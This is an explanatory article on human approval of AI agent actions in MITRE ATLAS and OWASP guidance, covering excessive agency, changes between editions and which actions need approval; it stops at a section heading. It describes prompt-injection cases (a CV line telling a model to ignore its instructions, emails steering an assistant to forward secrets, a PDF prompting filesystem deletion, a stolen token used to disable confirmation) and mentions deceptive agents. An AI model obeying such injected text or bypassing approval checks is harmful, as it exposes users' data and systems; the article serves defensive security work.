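# Human approval of AI agent actions in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP guidance

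## Why security guidance asks a person to approve an agent's actions

Human-in-the-loop approval requires a person to accept an AI agent's proposed action before it runs. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as searching a mailbox, changing a database record or posting a message, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Two widely used sources of security guidance recommend approval. ATLAS, maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose contributors write free guides to software security.

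The ATLAS text, which PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions* reproduces, tells developers to have the user or another human stakeholder approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* asks for the same approval, but only for "high-impact actions". OWASP gives a longer explanation, which depends on how an agent comes to act.

### How a model's output becomes an action

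A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to extensions, the term OWASP used in 2025 for what vendors variously call tools, skills or plugins, which let the model act on other systems. The application sends the model the user's request and a description of the available functions. The model outputs a function's name and parameter values, for example a send-mail function with a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary program code reads that output and calls the function. The result goes into the model's next input, and the process repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another call.

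Software can hold an action after the model proposes it and before the program makes the call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does this in Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. A user-confirmation feature pauses the agent before a given function executes and returns the function name and parameter values to the application, which asks the user to approve or reject the action. Without this pause or another check, the call runs as soon as the model has written it.

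An agent's mistakes do more harm than a chatbot's because the agent acts on them. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, quotes OWASP's 2026 edition as saying that "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that files issues for anything broken in a codebase. Without any attack, the model invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an on-call engineer may lose three hours looking for it.

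An attacker can also cause the wrong action through prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions, whether given directly or hidden in content the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

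David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct the comparison many security professionals make between prompt injection and SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command, so the database engine can never run the rest as one. A language model has no such division. It receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, mark untrusted passages or scan for known attacks, and David C accepts that some of these techniques make an attack harder. But they don't create a built-in separation between instructions and data, so prompt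 injection may never have a complete fix.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can use for their own ends. On this view, a developer should assume that an attacker who can get text in front of the model can use all of its tools, and should ask how bad that would be. OWASP's 2026 edition reaches the same conclusion and says to stop "trying to build a model that cannot be fooled."

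### Three root causes of excessive agency

OWASP calls the resulting weakness excessive agency. It lets a faulty or manipulated model output cause a damaging action. The term applies whatever made the model malfunction, whether a hallucination from a badly written but innocent prompt, an injection by a malicious user, a compromised extension, or a compromised peer in a multi-agent system. OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes, all in the system around the model.

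Excessive functionality means the agent's extensions can do things the task doesn't need. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. Excessive permissions means an extension has more rights on another system than it needs. In OWASP's example, an extension meant only to read data connects to a database with an identity that can also update, insert and delete records. Excessive autonomy means a high-impact action goes ahead with no independent check, as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

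An extension's functionality is the set of operations it offers to the model, while its permissions are the operations that the database or mail server will accept from the account it uses. The two are easy to confuse because too much of either can result in an agent that can delete things, but a developer can limit one without limiting the other. For example, an extension with a single "read" function may still log in as an administrator, and then a flaw in the extension's code exposes everything the administrator can do.

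### The mailbox example

OWASP illustrates all three causes with one example. An AI personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. It only needs to read messages, but the plugin the developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the assistant reads the message to summarise it, the model directs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

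OWASP offers a remedy for each cause. The second remedy uses OAuth, a standard way for a user to give an application limited access to an account.

| Root cause | OWASP's remedy | What becomes of the attacker's request |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | Use an extension that can only read mail | The application has no send function to run |
| Excessive permissions | Connect through an OAuth session with read-only scope | The mail service rejects the call |
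| Excessive autonomy | Have the user review every draft and press "send" | The draft waits, and the user has to notice what is wrong with it |

Approval, the remedy in the last row, addresses only autonomy. The agent still has the send function and permission to use it, but the developer requires a person to approve each email before it is sent. Unlike the first two remedies, approval depends on the user reading the draft, noticing a stranger's address and declining. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative treats the overloading of human reviewers as a threat in its own right. Approval of outgoing mail also doesn't stop the agent from searching the inbox for secrets beforehand.

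Approval is arguably the weakest of the three remedies for this product. A summariser has no reason to send mail, so the user loses nothing if the developer removes that ability. OWASP joins the remedies with "and/or" and does not rank them, but a developer who kept the send function and added a confirmation box would be relying on the user's attention for no benefit.

If the assistant is supposed to answer mail, however, it needs the send function and permission to send. The developer can narrow both, perhaps to replies within existing threads, but the product can't work without them. Approval is appropriate here because the assistant needs the same ability that makes it dangerous. OWASP illustrates the approval rule with a similar case, an application that writes and posts social media content for a user. The extension that carries out the "post" operation contains the approval routine.

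Even a read-only assistant can leak private data. OWASP's 2026 edition, as Invicti reports, warns about display software that automatically fetches external resources mentioned in a model's output. An injected instruction could make the model put private text into the address of an image, and the user's mail program would send that text to the attacker when it tried to load the image. An approval step on sending email would not prevent this, because the user would never press "send". The remedies in the table close only the route that the example describes, so a developer has to look for other routes separately.

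### Approval among the other defences

The 2025 entry gives eight measures that can prevent excessive agency, and approval is the sixth. The first three limit what the agent can attempt. OWASP tells developers to offer the model only the extensions it needs, to keep each extension to the functions it needs, and to avoid open-ended extensions such as one that runs any shell command. If an application has to write a file, an extension that only writes files is safer than one that runs shell commands.

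The next two measures concern permissions on other systems. An agent that recommends products may only need to read one table of a product database, and the database itself should block any other access. OWASP also wants extensions to run in the user's context, which means that they act on other systems under that user's identity and with the least privilege necessary. An extension that reads a user's code repository should have the user log in through OAuth, with the narrowest scope that works. A shared high-privilege account would let one user's agent open every other user's files, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

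OWASP's next recommendation after approval is complete mediation, the principle that every request made through an extension is checked against security policy. OWASP puts this check in the downstream system, meaning the mail server, database or other service that receives the request. It tells developers not to rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed, because prompt injection can influence that decision. Suppose a developer instructs the model never to forward mail outside the company. An attacker's message arrives in the same sequence of tokens as that rule, and whether the model follows the rule depends on what it predicts next. A mail server that blocks outside recipients checks the recipient field, so the attacker's text doesn't affect the result, however persuasive it is.

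Asking a second model to judge the first one's proposals offers limited protection, because a model that reads the same poisoned content may be manipulated by it too. According to the ATLAS text that PromptRiskDB reproduces, dedicated audit agents may assist the approver, but a human makes the final decision.

Human approval is useful even when downstream systems check every request, because a policy engine can establish that an action is permitted but usually can't tell whether the user intended it. In the mailbox case, suppose the assistant is allowed to send mail, acts under the user's own identity, and works for a user who often writes to people outside the company. The attacker's forwarding request then passes every authorisation check because the user is entitled to send that mail, even though the user doesn't want to send it. An approval step asks the user, who is the only person who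 can confirm whether the action was intended.

It is less clear how far a system can rely on human approval. David C recommends deterministic safeguards that do not depend on a model, monitoring, techniques that make injection harder, and better awareness among developers, but does not list human approval. David C also passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an assistant that reads mail from strangers would have no privileged tools. This is safe, but it rules out the most convenient form of an assistant that answers mail. Approval is partly a way to keep such products without letting the model act unchecked. David C advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be the wrong use for a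 language model.

The eighth preventive measure is secure coding, especially sanitizing inputs. OWASP then adds two measures that only limit damage: logging what extensions do and capping how many actions can run in a given time. In the mailbox case, a cap on sending would slow the theft and give someone a chance to notice it.

### Who publishes the guidance, and its standing

MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres in the United States, describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" of attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams (MITRE, 2023). It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. In ATLAS, a technique is a method of attack, and a mitigation is a defence linked to one or more techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*,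 report that one project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 10 mitigations, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

Excessive agency comes from a different kind of document, OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks risks so that developers know where to start. Up to 2025, practitioners voted on the ranking. For the 2026 edition, Invicti reports, OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the rest to a record of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection stayed first because of the vote, although incident counts alone would have dropped it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes the low count to well-defended systems producing fewer recorded exploits, which is plausible but hard to check from the counts. The vote and the incident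 data both supported moving excessive agency up.

The third document, OWASP's *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* (2025), is a threat model from the Agentic Security Initiative, a group within OWASP. In threat modelling, the builders of a particular system ask what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. *Agentic AI* provides a reference architecture and 17 numbered threats that readers can compare with their own design. It lists human confirmation of high-risk actions as one of several controls against agents that pursue a goal by harmful or deceptive means.

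None of the three is a law or leads to certification. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing software, points out that OWASP is neither a regulator nor a standards body, and OWASP's documents have no legal force of their own. The threat model opens with a notice that it is not legal advice. MITRE offers ATLAS for threat assessment, internal attack exercises and the sharing of incident reports. Even so, according to Respan, auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. A customer can also write it into a contract or security questionnaire, and then it matters which edition the customer meant.

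## Finding the current approval rule and what changed between editions

As of late 2026, the current approval rules are in one entry of OWASP's Top 10, LLM03:2026 (Excessive Agency), and two ATLAS entries. AML.M0029 is the ATLAS mitigation devoted to human approval, while AML.M0020, which covers guardrails in general, has a more specific rule about which actions need approval. OWASP's agentic threat model adds some advice and partly conflicts with ATLAS on who may approve actions.

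OWASP numbers its entries by rank, so the numbers change with each edition. Excessive agency was eighth in 2023, sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. In the 2025 edition, LLM03 was supply chain risks and LLM08 was weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text. "LLM03" in a security questionnaire that gives no year could therefore refer to a developer's suppliers or to approval of an agent's actions.

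| Text | Date | Entry | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10, 2023 edition (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | August and October 2023 | LLM08 | A human approves all actions |
| OWASP Top 10, 2025 edition | November 2024 | LLM06 | A human approves high-impact actions |
| OWASP Top 10, 2026 edition | August 2026 | LLM03 | A human approves high-impact actions |
| OWASP *Agentic AI*, version 1.1 | December 2025 | T7 | A human confirms high-risk actions |
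| ATLAS, human approval | Created October 2025, modified December 2025 | AML.M0029 | A human approves the agent's actions, with oversight in proportion to the consequences |
| ATLAS, guardrails | Created March 2025, modified July 2026 | AML.M0020 | A human approves high-impact, irreversible, privileged or externally visible actions |

OWASP (2026) dates the release page for its newest edition 3 August, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the release date as 4 August. It is therefore better to cite the edition and entry number in a contract than a date.

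### From all actions to high-impact actions

In 2023 OWASP told developers to have a human approve all actions before the application took them. Read literally, this covers searching a mailbox as well as deleting it. An agent may make dozens of calls to answer one request, so a product that required approval for each one would be close to useless. The rule was also broader than the problem it addressed, because the same OWASP entry described excessive autonomy as a missing check on high-impact actions.

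The 2025 edition removed the mismatch by telling developers to "require a human to approve high-impact actions before they are taken." This makes the rule practical, but developers must now decide which actions count as high-impact, and OWASP gives them examples but no test. A developer who lets an agent archive old records without human approval breaks the 2023 rule but may well comply with the 2025 one if the records are easy to restore.

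The rest of OWASP's 2025 clause allows the approval step to be in the extension or in a downstream system outside the LLM application. For instance, a payment extension could show the user the amount and recipient for approval before it contacts the bank, or the bank could hold the transfer until the account holder confirms it in the bank's own app. In both designs, ordinary software enforces the pause, and the model does not control whether it happens.

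OWASP's guidance is slightly ambiguous about who must approve an action. The measure is headed "Require user approval", and in the example the user approves their own social media post, but the sentence under the heading mentions only "a human". A company that sends an agent's requests to a supervisor meets that wording, and it would be odd to fail the company because of the heading.

The 2026 revision seems to have left the approval rule unchanged. The security company Citadelo reports that the mitigations changed little from 2025, because the three root causes are the same, and that OWASP still recommends having a human approve high-impact actions. So a team that built its approval step for LLM06:2025 probably doesn't have to redesign it for LLM03:2026, but it does have to update the reference.

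Contributors drafting the 2026 entry worked on what happens to a user's authority when one agent passes work to another, a problem the 2025 text barely touches. In their example, a user who has no right to approve refunds asks a support agent to prepare a large one. The support agent delegates the task to a finance agent that runs under a privileged service account. If the finance agent checks only that the request came from the support agent, the unauthorised refund may go through. The contributors proposed carrying the user's identity and authorisation through every call, checking them in the downstream system, and requiring approval for high-impact actions.

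In the refund case, showing a confirmation box to the original user would do no good, because that user wants the refund and would click "yes". The approver has to be someone with authority over refunds, and requiring approval from "a human" doesn't guarantee that.

Contributors also drafted a stronger version of the 2025 advice on rate limiting, with thresholds that could halt an agent, slow it down or send its activity to a person for review. A threshold could count calls or add up a value across them, so that fifty refunds of £20 would trigger a review that no single refund would. Both drafts were proposals, and a team should check the published entry before citing either as OWASP's rule.

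### Why excessive agency moved up to third

ReversingLabs, a software security vendor, reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, which moved supply chain risks down to fourth and data and model poisoning to fifth. Prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information stayed in the top two places.

The 2026 edition was the first to combine the practitioners' vote with incident data. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP took the incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of harm caused by AI. In OWASP's September announcement (OWASP, 2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, described the change as testing the community's expertise against real incidents. Invicti quotes OWASP as writing in the edition that the vote and the data "parted ways in specific, useful places".

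The expert vote and the incident data disagreed on prompt injection but agreed on excessive agency. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record "agree most clearly". Zenity sells security products for AI agents and backs the OWASP project, so Bargury has an interest in the result, but Invicti gives the same account. Because they agreed, excessive agency would most likely still have risen if OWASP had given the incidents half the weight instead of a quarter, though prompt injection might have lost first place.

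The ranking is weaker evidence for approval in particular. Incident records can show that agents took damaging actions, but not how many of those actions a reviewer would have stopped. Bargury's advice is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts", which sounds more like limiting tools and permissions than adding a confirmation box. The move to third place is a good reason for a team to examine its agents sooner, but not a reason to prefer approval to the other remedies.

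### The ATLAS rule, clause by clause

AML.M0029 has two short paragraphs, which are in tension with each other. In the opening sentence, MITRE writes that "Systems should require the user or another human stakeholder to approve" an agent's actions before the agent takes them. This puts the requirement on the system. MITRE also files the entry under "Technical - AI" rather than "Policy", the category it uses for measures such as user training. A memo telling staff to watch the agent would therefore not meet the requirement. Neither would reviewing the logs the next morning, because approval has to come before the action.

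In the next clause, MITRE accepts technical staff or subject-matter experts from a business unit as approvers, depending on the use case. This is broader than approval by the user, and often better. If an agent proposes to change the structure of a production database, the employee who typed the request may not know what the change will break, while a database administrator can judge it. For a payment to a new supplier, the right approver is more likely to be in the finance department.

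Audit agents may assist the approver but not make the final decision. For example, an audit agent could compare a proposed payment with earlier invoices and point out that the bank details have changed, but it could not release the payment.

In the second paragraph, MITRE concedes that the security benefit may conflict with the overhead of additional approvals, and says that oversight should follow "the degree of consequence of the task at hand." Minor, repetitive tasks with basic tools may need only minimal human oversight, while systems with significant consequences may need approval from several stakeholders across several organisations. OWASP's 2025 clause has no counterpart to this last provision. Few companies will need it, but it could suit an agent that operates infrastructure shared by several companies, where one operator's approval might expose the others to harm.

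It is hard for an assessor to tell whether AML.M0029 requires approval of every action. Its first sentence makes no exceptions. Its second paragraph relaxes the rule for minor tasks, but "minimal human oversight" may not mean no approval. It could mean one approval for a batch of similar actions, or a weekly check of a sample of them. On the strictest reading, ATLAS still calls for approval of every action, as OWASP did in 2023.

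The proportionate reading is better supported because MITRE adopts it in AML.M0020, the entry on guardrails, which are checks placed between users, tools and the model. MITRE tells developers there to "Require human approval for high-impact, irreversible, privileged, or externally visible actions" and refers them to AML.M0029. This list would be pointless if every action needed approval. A developer can reasonably treat the four categories as the minimum that needs approval and use the consequence test in AML.M0029 to decide how much scrutiny each case gets.

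MITRE mentions approval in two more entries, and in both the need for it depends partly on what the model has read. Under AML.M0030, developers should consider blocking automatic tool use, or asking the user to confirm it, once untrusted data enters the model's context. For high-consequence actions, they should consider always asking. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email might then have to ask before adding a calendar entry, which would ordinarily be harmless. An assistant that reads strangers' mail all day would have to ask nearly every time, which may be why MITRE says only "consider".

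AML.M0021 covers instructions to the model, for example in a system prompt, the standing text that a developer places ahead of the user's request. One suggested instruction is to request human approval before unsafe, privileged, irreversible or externally visible actions when untrusted content is in the model's context. This is the weakest of the four measures, because the model has to follow the instruction when its context may also contain an attacker's instruction not to. MITRE says that such guidelines work best together with guardrails. A developer can follow AML.M0021's suggestion with a line in the system prompt, but if that is the only approval rule, the system doesn't enforce approval.

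### When the ATLAS rule appeared and what has changed since

MITRE's data file for July 2026 lists 29 October 2025 as the creation date of AML.M0029, the approval rule. Five other mitigations have the same date. Three concern permissions for agents and their tools, one is AML.M0030 on untrusted data, and one protects an agent's memory. ATLAS version 5.0.0, from September 2025, contained 26 mitigations, which matches the number of IDs from AML.M0000 to AML.M0025. MITRE must therefore have added the approval rule in a later release, as part of a batch on agents.

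The file lists 23 December 2025 as the date AML.M0029 was last modified. Eleven other mitigations share that date, including some unrelated to approval, such as those on encryption and checking that files are unaltered. This looks like an edit across the whole catalogue, and probably not a rethinking of the approval advice. MITRE had recorded no further change to AML.M0029 by the July 2026 release.

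The advice around AML.M0029 did change. MITRE created AML.M0020 and AML.M0021 in March 2025 and AML.M0029 in October 2025. The two older entries now refer to AML.M0029, so MITRE must have added those references after that. It last revised both entries on 31 July 2026. A team that reviewed ATLAS in late 2025 and now checks only whether AML.M0029 has changed would find nothing new, and could miss the list of four categories in AML.M0020.

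Teams that map their controls to attacks also need to know which techniques are linked to a mitigation. The record for AML.M0029 doesn't list them and cites no references, so teams have to take the links from elsewhere in ATLAS and should note which monthly release they used. The July file describes attacks that an approval step could plausibly interrupt. In one attack, added that month, a tool returns poisoned instructions mixed with legitimate results. The tool appears to work normally, but the instructions direct the agent to call further tools or send data to an attacker. A person who has to approve the next call has a chance to question it, for example if a weather lookup has led to an outgoing file transfer.

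### The agentic threat model

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative published version 1.0 of *Agentic AI - Threats and Mitigations* in February 2025 and version 1.1, which adds threats T16 and T17, in December 2025. The advice closest to the Top 10's approval rule is under T7, on misaligned or deceptive agents, where OWASP recommends human confirmation of "high-risk actions". OWASP doesn't explain whether "high-risk" differs from the Top 10's "high-impact", and a team that has to satisfy both can sensibly keep a single list of actions. Under T11, on attacks through generated code, OWASP also recommends flagging AI-generated code with elevated privileges for manual review.

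T16 covers abuse of the protocols that connect agents to tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, and to each other, such as Agent2Agent. One attack OWASP lists is "consent bypass", where a flaw in the protocol leads to an action that nobody authorised. OWASP recommends strong authentication between agents, validation of protocol data, narrow limits on delegation, encryption and logging. T17 covers compromised components, such as a malicious library or tool. The defences include digital signatures, peer review and isolated environments.

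Both new threats are ways around an existing approval requirement, and neither comes with a new one. The Top 10 allows a developer to put the approval routine inside an extension. If an attacker compromises that extension, the altered code can skip the routine and make the call. A confirmation step in the downstream system would still work after this attack, provided that the extension can't also supply the confirmation.

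### Whether another agent may approve

MITRE and OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative disagree most clearly about whether a machine can give the final approval. Under MITRE's AML.M0029, a human always makes the final decision. In version 1.1 of its threat model, the initiative accepts "two-agent or human validation" for authentication changes, such as changes to how someone logs in. Under that wording, two agents could approve the change without any person seeing it. OWASP's Top 10 is closer to MITRE because it calls for human approval of any high-impact action, which would usually include a login change.

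MITRE and OWASP differ in a similar way on the most serious decisions. MITRE calls for more people as the stakes rise, possibly from several organisations. Under T12, which concerns attackers who corrupt messages between agents, OWASP recommends "multi-agent consensus verification for mission-critical decision-making processes." A system could follow both by requiring the agents to agree first and then asking a person. But OWASP doesn't mention the person at that point, and a developer could easily take the agents' agreement as sufficient.

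There is a reasonable case for letting agents validate each other. OWASP points out that attackers can exploit the scale and complexity of agentic systems to overwhelm human reviewers, especially where many agents interact. A second agent can check every request at any hour and may catch more than a tired employee who approves hundreds a day.

Two agents that read the same poisoned email may not give independent opinions. A validating agent is more useful when it sees only the structured request (which account, what change, on whose authority) and never the content that prompted it. Even then, it is odd to omit human approval for authentication changes, because an attacker who gets one login change approved can come back later as a legitimate user.

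A developer who has to satisfy both documents can follow the stricter one. OWASP accepts either of two options for authentication changes, but only human validation also meets AML.M0029. The second agent can still do the checks MITRE allows and pass its findings to the person who decides.

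## Deciding which actions need approval

OWASP's 2025 rule covers only high-impact actions, so a developer has to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval and which can run immediately. OWASP and MITRE variously identify the actions that need approval by their privilege, impact, reversibility or consequence. These criteria often lead to different decisions about the same action.

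### Four tests that give different answers

Neither MITRE nor OWASP defines all four terms, but ordinary usage distinguishes them well enough. Privilege is the authority an action uses, such as an administrator's rights or access to a restricted file. Impact is the size of the direct effect, such as how many records the action changes, how much money it moves or how many people it reaches. Reversibility is whether someone can restore the earlier state with acceptable effort and expense. Consequence is how the action affects the people who depend on its result, which can be much larger or smaller than the direct effect.

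| Action | Privilege needed | Direct impact | Reversible? | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a salary file | High | None, because nothing changes | Nothing to restore, but a leak is permanent | Depends on where the data goes next |
| Send one email | Low | Small | No | Usually minor, occasionally severe |
| Change one dose in a patient's record | Moderate | One field | Yes, until someone acts on it | Possibly a serious injury |
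| Regenerate every thumbnail on a website | Low | Thousands of files | Yes | Almost none |

A developer who considers only privilege would require approval for the salary file but not the email, while one who considers only reversibility would probably do the opposite. Impact and consequence differ in the last two rows. Software can undo a changed dose in a second, but a nurse may have already given the changed dose to a patient.

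### The test behind each document's examples

The table below includes OWASP's AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet and two entries from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020). The cheat sheet is a short guide for developers, and Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* reproduces it.

| Text | What needs approval | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2023, Prompt Injection | Privileged operations | Sending or deleting email |
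| OWASP 2023, Insecure Plugin Design | Any action by a sensitive plugin | None |
| OWASP 2025, Prompt Injection | High-risk actions, privileged operations | None |
| OWASP 2025, Excessive Agency | High-impact actions | Deleting documents, posting to social media, sending mail |
| OWASP *Agentic AI*, version 1.1 | High-risk actions | Financial, medical and administrative functions; AI-generated code with elevated privileges; authentication changes |
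| OWASP cheat sheet, in Y-Security's copy | High-impact or irreversible actions | Sending email, running code, deleting from a database, transferring funds |
| MITRE, AML.M0020 | High-impact, irreversible, privileged or externally visible actions | None |
| MITRE, AML.M0029 | The agent's actions, with oversight in proportion to consequence | None |

OWASP's three examples under Excessive Agency either destroy something or send something out in the user's name. None needs more than an ordinary user's permissions, so an action can be high-impact without being privileged. The examples don't include a read, but OWASP offers them as illustrations, not a complete list, so reads may still need approval.

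OWASP's agentic threat model decides which actions need approval mostly by subject. It calls for explicit user approval of tool executions "involving financial, medical, or administrative functions". This rule is easy to implement because a developer can label each tool once, without estimating harm. But the categories are crude. Looking up an exchange rate involves a financial function, so read literally, the rule requires approval for it, while an email that gives away a trade secret may fall outside every category. The labels are a good reason to look closely at a tool, but they aren't enough to decide whether an action needs approval.

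"Privileged" is the hardest term to interpret. OWASP's 2023 Prompt Injection entry gave sending and deleting email as examples of privileged operations. Anyone can send email from their own account, so "privileged" there seems to mean that the agent is using authority the user has delegated to it. In 2025 OWASP kept the phrase but dropped the email examples and put it under a heading about high-risk actions. The software vendor Superblocks summarises the 2026 entry's advice as "human approval on consequential actions", though that may be the vendor's wording rather than OWASP's.

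In AML.M0026, MITRE applies "privileged" to the agent instead of the action. A privileged agent has more rights than a normal user, and MITRE advises restricting its permissions to what its task requires. For example, a maintenance agent that runs as an administrator is privileged even when it is only checking the time.

The number of actions that fall under AML.M0020 depends on what "privileged" means. If it means using authority lent by the user, then everything an assistant does in its user's account is privileged, including opening a message, and the developer must again require approval for every action. If it means using rights that an ordinary user lacks, then sending mail from the user's own account is not privileged, but it still needs approval because it is externally visible. The narrower meaning is therefore more useful and loses little. MITRE also advises, in AML.M0027, that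 an agent acting for one user should not have permissions that the user couldn't have. A personal assistant built that way would rarely propose a privileged action in the narrow sense, so most of the actions that need approval would fall under the other three categories.

OWASP's 2023 entry on Insecure Plugin Design based approval on the tool, calling for manual authorisation and confirmation of any action by a sensitive plugin. Like the 2023 rule on excessive agency, it did not distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones. OWASP no longer has a separate entry for plugins. According to Respan, the entry's concerns now fall under Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

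OWASP's cheat sheet treats irreversibility as a reason to require approval. Y-Security's copy of it calls for explicit approval of "high-impact or irreversible actions", so an action with a small effect still needs approval if nobody can undo it. OWASP's agentic threat model mentions irreversible actions as a possible result of attacks on the protocols between agents, but does not use irreversibility to decide which actions need approval.

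OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists ten risks but gives no test for which actions need approval. An article about agent security on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish, recommends approval of high-impact actions. A team that needs an OWASP source on irreversibility can cite the cheat sheet.

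### An invented example with 200 actions

Suppose an office assistant takes 200 actions in an eight-hour day: 170 reads, 20 drafts, 8 sent emails and 2 deletions. If every action needs approval, the user gets a request roughly every two and a half minutes. Requiring approval only for sends and deletions reduces that to 10 requests a day, or one every 48 minutes.

Applying AML.M0020 gives the same 10 approval requests. MITRE joins the four categories with "or", so an action needs approval if it fits any one of them. The emails are externally visible, and the deletions are irreversible if the assistant deletes files permanently. Reads and drafts in the user's own account normally fit none of the categories. The developer could reduce the number further, to 8, by keeping deleted files in a recoverable bin for thirty days, although emptying the bin would then need approval.

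The cheat sheet recommends setting limits on autonomy by risk level, and its sample code uses four levels. In Y-Security's copy, reading and searching are low risk, and writing a file is medium. Sending email and running code are high, while deleting from a database and transferring funds are critical. By default, the program is supposed to approve only low-risk actions automatically. If drafts count as writes, the user would get 30 requests, which seems too many because a draft does nothing until someone sends it. The four levels appear only in the sample code, so a team shouldn't cite them as an OWASP requirement.

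Y-Security's code has a serious bug, so developers should not copy it as printed. It stores the levels as words and compares them alphabetically to decide whether an action is at or below the threshold. "Critical" and "high" come before "low", so the program approves those actions automatically. "Medium" comes after "low", so medium-risk actions go to a person. The office assistant's user would have to approve all 20 drafts but would never be asked about the 8 emails or the 2 deletions.

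Raising the threshold to "medium" to cut requests from 30 to 10 would instead let every action run without approval, because all four words come at or before "medium" in the alphabet. Storing the levels as numbers from 1 to 4 fixes the problem.

### Reading confidential data in bulk

The rule that gives 10 requests treats all 170 reads as harmless. Suppose one of them opens the salary file for the whole company. A developer who defines impact as change would let it run, because it changes nothing. The sample code in the cheat sheet also rates reading a file as low risk, whatever the file contains.

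In this case, it is usually better to remove access than to add approval. Elsewhere in Y-Security's copy of the cheat sheet, a sample file-reading tool can open only one reports folder and refuses file names that suggest keys or secrets. An office assistant with no payroll duties should have a similar limit. A payroll assistant does need the salaries, but asking for approval for each of 400 payslips would be pointless. A single request for the monthly run, stating the folder and the number of files, would give the approver more to judge.

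The danger of a read also depends on where the data can go afterwards. In one scenario from OWASP's threat model, hidden instructions make an office assistant search a user's data for sensitive information and then send it to the attacker in a calendar invitation. A developer who required approval only for sent emails would miss this. Approval should cover any call that delivers data to an outsider, such as an invitation, a shared link or a web request.

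### Reversible permission changes

A developer should judge a permission change by the worst action it makes possible, because the reversibility test can make the change look safer than it is. An administrator can restore the old setting in seconds, but while the new one is in force, people or programs may do things that nobody can undo. If an agent shares a folder with an outside address at noon and someone removes the share at one o'clock, the outsider may already have a copy.

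OWASP describes an attacker who gets an agent to take on temporary administrative rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. OWASP recommends that elevated permissions expire automatically. Expiry limits the damage, but an hour with administrative rights is long enough to copy a database, so a human should still approve granting them.

Changes that only remove access usually don't need approval. If a login token is stolen overnight, an agent that revokes it immediately is more useful than one that waits for approval. Some of these changes still need approval, such as locking out the only administrator during an outage.

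Requiring approval for changes to the approval setting does not protect it enough. MITRE records an attack that the security company DepthFirst demonstrated on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own devices. When the victim clicked a malicious link, a script stole the token used to control the assistant. The script then used the token to switch off user confirmation, which let it run commands on the victim's machine. The agent never proposed the change, so nobody had a chance to reject it. The developer has to keep this setting where neither the agent nor anyone using its control token can change it.

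### Tools that can do almost anything

A risk rating for each tool works only if the tool's uses are about equally dangerous. OWASP gives the example of an attacker tricking a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one, which uses the same function with a different number. According to Respan, the 2026 guidance is to send privileged calls through a deterministic policy engine that rechecks the intent and the arguments at execution time. A developer could use the same kind of check to decide whether a call needs approval, for example by requiring it for 500 seats but not for one.

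Giving a whole tool one risk rating works worst for shell access, which lets an agent run operating system commands. MITRE describes how researchers at HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF that made Anthropic's computer-use agent run a command to delete the whole filesystem. The agent could use the same tool to list the files in a folder. If the developer rates the tool as high-risk, the user has to approve every harmless listing, but a low-risk rating lets the deletion run without approval.

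Coding agents use the shell constantly. Many developers respond by turning on automatic acceptance, which leaves the agent with the developer's full permissions and minimal oversight, according to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It is better to run the agent on a disposable copy of the project, with no production credentials and restricted network access. Deleting every file there would do little harm, so most commands don't need approval. The agent still needs approval before it pushes code to a shared repository or deploys it, because other people then start to depend on the result.

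### Harmless steps that do harm in sequence

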